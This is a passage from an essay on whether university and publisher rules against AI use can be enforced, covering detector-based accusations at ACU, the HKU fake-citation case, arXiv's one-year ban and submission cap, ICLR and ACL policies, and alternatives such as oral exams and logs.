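Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, was one of the accused. ACU took six months to clear her and marked her transcript "results withheld" in the meantime. She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A student paramedic had to respond to a Turnitin report that attributed 84 per cent of an essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

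ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents that the ABC obtained suggest that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both could be true if staff opened cases based on a report alone and dismissed them months later.

Students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended. The OIA also suggests asking for notes and drafts, but to give students a chance to explain their work while the burden of proof stays on the university.

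### When the suspect is a researcher

The best-documented case involving a senior academic is from the University of Hong Kong. In October 2025 a journal published a paper on fertility by a doctoral student, with Professor Paul Yip as corresponding author. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reports that the publisher, Springer Nature, added a note dated 14 November saying the journal was investigating.

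The university opened an inquiry and confirmed on 17 December that AI had generated the false references (RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025)). Yip stepped down as associate dean, gave up research-related roles and applied to retract the paper. The student faced disciplinary proceedings, according to The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*. The university announced compulsory AI training for all its researchers.

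This case was much easier to prove than Yang's, because anyone can look up a reference. But the inquiry confirmed that the references were false and the AI use undeclared, which is different from catching someone who broke a ban. If the student had used AI just as heavily but checked every reference, the paper would probably have attracted no attention.

Staff usually face a different procedure from students. Universities tend to treat suspect coursework as a breach of the student code. A teacher reports it, and an officer or panel decides the case. Suspect research goes to a research-integrity inquiry, and a journal or funder may investigate separately. The university may then discipline the researcher under her employment contract. Intent also matters more in research cases. An American researcher who honestly misunderstood a disclosure rule might have broken it without committing research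 misconduct, while a student who makes the same mistake can lose all her marks.

A doctoral candidate can face either procedure. Minnesota treated Yang as a student because he was taking an exam, but a candidate who fabricates data in a published paper may also face a research inquiry. Doctoral candidates usually have more to lose than undergraduates, because they can't just repeat a module. They also have less protection than professors, who can give up an administrative post and still have a career.

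### Why proven cases don't measure breaches

Britain seems to have no official national count of AI misconduct findings, and many universities would struggle to contribute to one. The University of East Anglia doesn't routinely record AI cases separately, according to its freedom-of-information reply *FOI_25-148 Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence*. In a later reply, the university said its records put plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating in one category, so somebody would have to read the case files to find those involving AI.

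The OIA's figures cover two countries but count only complaints. The OIA received 4,234 in 2025, and about 210 of them (5 per cent) concerned academic discipline of any kind. Its *Sharing learning from complaints* calls the number about AI "small but growing". The OIA acknowledges that its data can't show how much AI use goes undetected, and that students may not bother to complain about light penalties.

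Even a complete national count would not measure how many people broke the rules. The number of findings is

*B* × *n* × *r* × *p* + *W*,

where *B* is the number of breaches, *n* the share that somebody notices, *r* the share of those that staff report, *p* the share of reported breaches that the university proves, and *W* the number of innocent people it finds guilty. Suppose students commit 2,000 breaches, staff notice a tenth of them and report half of those, and the university proves three-quarters of the reported cases. That gives 75 correct findings. If the university then persuades staff to report everything they notice, the number doubles to 150, although students are cheating no more than before.

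Ordinary decisions by universities change the number of misconduct cases they record. ACU lets lecturers deal with minor cases as "poor academic practice", which may keep those cases out of the misconduct figures. A university that turns off its detector will probably notice fewer breaches. Because rules differ, the same declared paragraph of AI text could be misconduct at one university and permitted at another. The count is an even less reliable measure of breaches in research, because most uses of AI leave nothing in the paper for a colleague to notice.

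### Universities that have given up detectors

ACU turned off Turnitin's AI detector on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot (ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025)). The university had found the tool ineffective, and Bergin reports that it had known of problems for more than a year. Turnitin warns that the tool can mistake human writing for AI writing and that universities should not punish a student based on its results alone.

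Other institutions have reached similar conclusions. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari coded, 16 reject or advise against detectors, five allow them only as an indicator, one requires them, and 32 don't mention them. Some institutions supplied several documents, so these counts don't show what share of universities has given up detectors.

Accusations continued at ACU after it dropped the detector. In September 2025 a student complained online that the university had accused them of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate. Lecturers can still refer students whose work has features they associate with AI, and ACU gives them guides to help. Nobody seems to have measured how often those referrals are wrong, so they may be more or less accurate than Turnitin's flags.

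### What closer monitoring costs

Investigations take a lot of staff time. If each of ACU's reported 6,000 referrals had taken only three hours, the total would have been 18,000 hours, or roughly ten people's full-time work for a year. Yang's case took far longer, involving four graders, a panel of five and a vice provost, and then several lawsuits. ACU blamed delays on a high number of referrals and too few staff, and an academic there told the ABC that colleagues were struggling to keep up.

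Students and staff also lose trust in each other. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a student who expected an interrogation but got a five-minute hearing with one question. At the hearing, the student learned that the panel also knew the detection technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) cites reports of withheld grades, failed subjects and emotional harm among students wrongly accused by universities or schools. Students can also suspect staff. The OIA rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had run a detector on dissertation feedback and accused the markers of using AI.

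The OIA warns universities that assumptions about AI writing could be biased against disabled students and people writing in a second language. Newby and one of the students whose complaints the OIA upheld are autistic, and other cases involve international students. These few published cases can't establish bias, particularly since disabled and international students are over-represented in OIA complaints of every kind. But a lecturer who looks for prose unlike a student's usual work will probably suspect someone whose English has improved or who had a tutor's help.

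Investigators can put private material into AI tools. Yang complained that Minnesota staff had disclosed his exam answers to ChatGPT and a detector. McKenzie dismissed the complaint, finding that he had cited no law against using AI to investigate cheating and that the answers in his exhibits didn't identify him. Her reasoning would be less reassuring for an unpublished thesis chapter, which could reveal its author's identity and results even with the name removed.

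Watching people while they work would produce better evidence than judging the text afterwards, but it intrudes more on their privacy. In Germany, the higher regional court of Thuringia held that the University of Erfurt's remote monitoring of exams violated data-protection law, according to DFN's legal bulletin of June 2026. The ruling doesn't prevent a university from supervising an exam in a hall, where an invigilator can see whether anyone is using a chatbot and no one is recorded at home.

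A research project can last for years, and much of the work happens on a researcher's own computer, so a university can't supervise it like an exam. To check whether the epidemiologist had used a chatbot, her university would have to record what she did on every device. The recordings would also capture her patients' notes, the manuscripts she was reviewing in confidence and her unpublished ideas, which many AI rules are meant to protect.

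## Which restrictions can be enforced, and is an unenforceable one worth having?

Some critics consider most bans on AI in research pointless because universities can't check compliance and the people the bans are meant to stop will ignore them. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (Chowdhury and Khan, 2026) cites a UNESCO report for the argument that prohibition alone is unenforceable in practice.

Others object that an unenforceable ban is unfair. If the epidemiologist obeys a ban and a rival ignores it, a hiring committee that assumes both obeyed will think the rival is simply more productive. Ansari similarly argues that marks mislead anyone who assumes students followed a rule that many of them probably broke. Chowdhury and Khan describe a "disclosure trap", in which students who declare permitted AI use fear lower marks for it.

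The fairness objection is harder to answer because it applies even to a ban that partly works. If half of researchers obey, the ban still does some good, but only those researchers bear the burden.

### Trust, norms and deterrence

One reply is that much of research already runs on trust. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv, a preprint server, before peer review. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that it "ran on reputational risk", since authors knew colleagues would notice their mistakes. That worked for decades, but it depended on readers being able to see the mistakes, and there are none to see if a chatbot did the analysis correctly. A closer comparison is the rule that reviewers mustn't show manuscripts to their friends. Journals can rarely check that either, but few people think they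 should drop the rule.

Reputation may also restrain newcomers less, because they have less of it to lose. Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others report in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that junior researchers produce a disproportionate share of invented references. That could also be because they use AI more or have had less training.

Another reply is that a rule can shape what people consider acceptable and give an institution grounds to act when a breach is obvious. The ICML experiment is the best evidence for the first claim, since the ban reduced AI use even though many reviewers broke it. But those reviewers had agreed to the ban, and the one imposed by the cancer journals had no clear lasting effect.

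The third reply is that catching some offenders deters others. ICML caught 4 to 5 per cent of the reviewers under its ban, and probably between a fifth and a half broke it, so an offender's risk was somewhere between one in eleven and one in four. Nobody seems to have tested whether raising that risk changes behaviour. We can at least work out roughly how high it would have to be. Someone who obeys only out of fear will do so if

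*p* × *L* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is how bad the punishment would be, and *g* is what she gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose the epidemiologist would mind the punishment as much as losing 400 hours of work. If AI saves her seven hours a week, she would lose about 320 hours over a 46-week year by obeying a total ban, so the chance of punishment would have to be about 80 per cent a year to make her comply. Looking up the references in a paper might take her two hours, so a chance of just over 0.5 per cent per paper would be enough to make her do it. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two rules would still be large with other numbers.

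A rule that can't be checked can still be worth having if people accept the reason for it and can obey it easily. A rule against pasting a colleague's manuscript into a public chatbot meets both conditions. A department where half the staff rely on AI would neither accept the reason for a total ban nor find it easy to obey.

### What an institution would have to prove

To enforce a ban, an institution has to prove that someone used AI, which a finished paper rarely does.

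A disclosure rule looks milder but is no easier to enforce. If a paper contains no disclosure, an editor still has to prove that the author used AI in a way that required one. The advantage is that an honest author can usually comply by writing a sentence.

To enforce a rule that confidential data must not leave the institution, a university has to rely on network records and account logs for evidence. It can block a chatbot on its own computers or find an upload afterwards, but it can't see what a researcher pastes into a private account at home. ICML's hidden phrases are only partial evidence of a leak, because they don't show whether the reviewer ran the LLM on their own machine.

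An error that the author should have caught is the easiest thing to prove in a paper. Anyone can check whether a cited article exists, and a rule against fake citations needn't depend on whether a person or a chatbot invented them.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check the output. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to do so. Dietterich's examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments".

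The authors may not submit to arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. Sigurðsson describes this second stage more leniently in CERN Courier (2026), saying that arXiv imposes it in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. He also says arXiv is enforcing existing standards, not introducing new ones. arXiv uses an algorithm to detect suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

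Some academics thought the penalty far too harsh. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the economist James Miller, who asked what happens if an author can't verify a source because it is in a language he doesn't know. Not knowing the language makes it hard to judge what the source says, but the author can usually still find out whether it exists. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI, objected that a single leftover prompt is sloppy but doesn't justify a permanent restriction. If Sigurðsson's account is right, the restriction usually isn't permanent.

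The treatment of co-authors is harder to defend, because Dietterich's rule makes every author responsible for the whole paper. In ScienceAlert, Vitomir Kovanovic calls it harsh to ban dozens of people because one of them included an invented reference. arXiv partly accepts this objection, and would let a collaboration of thousands deal with the member responsible instead of suspending the whole collaboration. A group of ten apparently gets no such exception, although its statistician may never have seen the reference list.

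Kovanovic also notes that arXiv doesn't ban people for poor evidence or illogical arguments, which can do more damage. But moderators would have to judge those case by case, and authors would dispute the judgements. An invented reference is a minor fault, but it makes a practical test because it is easy to prove.

### Can arXiv police it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts a year will contain invented references, and that arXiv staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few cases, he argues, authors will have little reason to change.

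The figures support his concern about scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated that almost 147,000 invented references appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives their estimated rates as 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a preprint server popular in the social sciences. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They already reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, but most invented references still get through.

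Automated checks help but make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17 per cent of references in a set of AI survey papers couldn't be traced, because software had misread many of the references when extracting them from PDFs. So someone has to check flagged references by hand before anyone loses a year's access.

Richardson is right that arXiv can't pursue every case, but it may not need to. Checking references takes little effort, so even a small risk of a one-year ban could persuade an ordinary researcher to do it. The threat of a ban will probably have less effect on paper mills, which sell authorship of dubious papers and which Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin sees as the main target. A mill can run its references through a checker and sell the next paper to a different customer. There don't seem to be any figures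 yet on whether invented references have become rarer since May.

The test may also become less useful. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from AI search tools designed for academics and found that the tools almost never invent sources. They still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. An author who never reads her sources could pass arXiv's test by switching to one of these tools, and a moderator would have to read the cited papers to catch her.

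### ICLR and ACL

For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of LLMs. In November 2025, it announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. It would use AI detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

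Its announcement followed an outside scan of the submissions. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the scan classed 21 per cent of reviews as fully AI-generated and 9 per cent of papers as more than half AI-written. Nine per cent of the 19,525 valid submissions would be about 1,750 papers.

ICLR (2026) reports desk-rejecting 779 papers for violations of all kinds. It doesn't say how many were rejected for invented references, but says these partly explain the high total. At least three people checked each paper with flagged references, because the software also flagged harmless things such as translated titles. Authors could appeal. We don't know how many of the 1,750 papers disclosed AI use or how many were withdrawn by their authors. But by ICLR's own account, it enforced its policy on papers largely by looking for invented references. An author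 who hid her AI use but checked the output was therefore unlikely to be caught.

ICLR treated reviews similarly, running two detectors on all of them and telling the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs considered this when judging a review's quality. ICLR removes reviewers who repeatedly write bad reviews, whereas ICML punished reviewers for using AI at all. ICLR's approach avoids penalising a good review that a chatbot polished, but it does nothing for an author who didn't want her manuscript put into a chatbot.

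The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further on errors, rejecting more than 100 already accepted papers during final checks for its 2026 conference after experts confirmed that the papers cited non-existent work. ACL considered this a breach "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", which makes its rule simpler than arXiv's, which in principle requires evidence that an LLM was involved. ACL's penalty also seems more proportionate, since authors may resubmit through the normal process.

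### Rules that don't mention AI

Rule-makers can also avoid having to prove AI use by restricting something that anyone can check. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles that hadn't passed peer review, because so many appeared to be AI-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-written papers were more common among reviews than among ordinary research papers, but that there were almost six times as many AI-written research papers as AI-written reviews. The restriction therefore misses roughly six in seven AI-written papers. It could also halve the number of papers in one field, Computers and Society.

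On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that a small proportion of authors take up much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

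arXiv can enforce the cap almost perfectly, but enforcement doesn't guarantee that it works. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers in October. One month is too short to judge, and submissions might have risen even more without the cap. There is also an obvious loophole. According to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), the physicist Victor Galitski warned that co-authors can take turns submitting.

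The cap also affects careful, productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. The NIH's limit of six grant applications a year has the same weakness. These caps protect the people who check submissions, but a careless author can still submit two bad papers a month.

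### Logs, oral examinations and supervised work

A university that wants better evidence can provide an approved AI tool and keep logs of its use. This suits research with confidential data, because the university can protect the data and check where it went. But the university has to pay for the licence and secure storage, and researchers can still use private accounts. A scholar who thinks managers read the logs may also avoid asking about controversial topics. It would be better for researchers to keep their own logs, as Arizona recommends, and produce them only if someone questions the work.

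A chatbot can't take an oral examination for the candidate, at least in person. Ansari classes these exams as "assurance", meaning evidence of a student's ability that doesn't depend on AI's current weaknesses. They take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage second-language speakers and people who need accommodations. They suit doctorates, many of which already end with one, but not journals or conferences. Having two people question an author of each ICLR submission for 20 minutes would take about 13,000 hours.

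Supervised work gives the clearest evidence of unaided ability. Ansari describes an undergraduate course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The failure rate, which had been between 2 and 6 per cent for four years, rose to 18 per cent. Other things changed at the same time, so the format may not explain all of the increase. Minnesota could probably have avoided most of its dispute with Haishan Yang by holding his eight-hour exam in a supervised room. But a supervised exam can cover only a few skills, so this approach suits qualifying exams better than research.

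Teachers can also ask students for evidence of understanding, such as drafts, annotated sources or an explanation of why they chose a method. Ansari warns that students can reconstruct this material afterwards, and recommends pairing it with a short oral or supervised check. In that study, 21 of the 55 policy documents mention checking students' work orally or by looking at how they produced it. Ansari acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the framework built on these ideas makes assessment more valid.

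For published research, the best equivalent is to ask for evidence that other people can check. If the epidemiologist shares her code and the results of her accuracy checks, a reviewer can judge the diagnoses whether a person or an AI produced them. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI reviewing company, suggests in 澎湃新闻 that preprint servers use software to test code and verify references. She has a commercial interest in this, but such checks would find errors that a ban on AI wouldn't. Sharing and checking evidence makes more work for authors and reviewers, and patient records usually have to stay private.

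The table compares the main types of rule, including caps and supervised tests.

| Rule | Can anyone detect a breach? | What the institution must prove | Main cost | Effect on academic freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Sometimes in text, rarely in ideas or analysis | The person used AI | Honest researchers lose the tool, and some innocent people face accusations | Large for a scholar's own research, small for reviewing other people's work |
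| Ban by default | As for an outright ban | The person used AI without permission | Staff time spent on requests | Moderate, or small if approval is quick |
| Disclosure rule | A missing disclosure is obvious, but the AI use often isn't | The person used AI in a way that required disclosure | Record-keeping and possible stigma | Small |
| Approved-tool rule | Usually on the university's systems, rarely on private ones | The person used another tool or sent it protected data | Licences, secure logs and dependence on a supplier | Small for confidential data, larger for public data and research on AI itself |
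| Penalty for unchecked errors | Easily for invented references, less so for misused real ones | The error exists and the author is responsible | Checks by hand and appeals | Small, though innocent co-authors may share the penalty |
| Cap on submissions | Almost always | The author exceeded the number | Delays for careful, productive authors | Limits publication but not methods |
| Oral or supervised test | Usually, if the test is in person | The candidate used AI in the room, or can't do or explain the work | Examiners' time and accommodations | Small for students, large if applied to everyday research |
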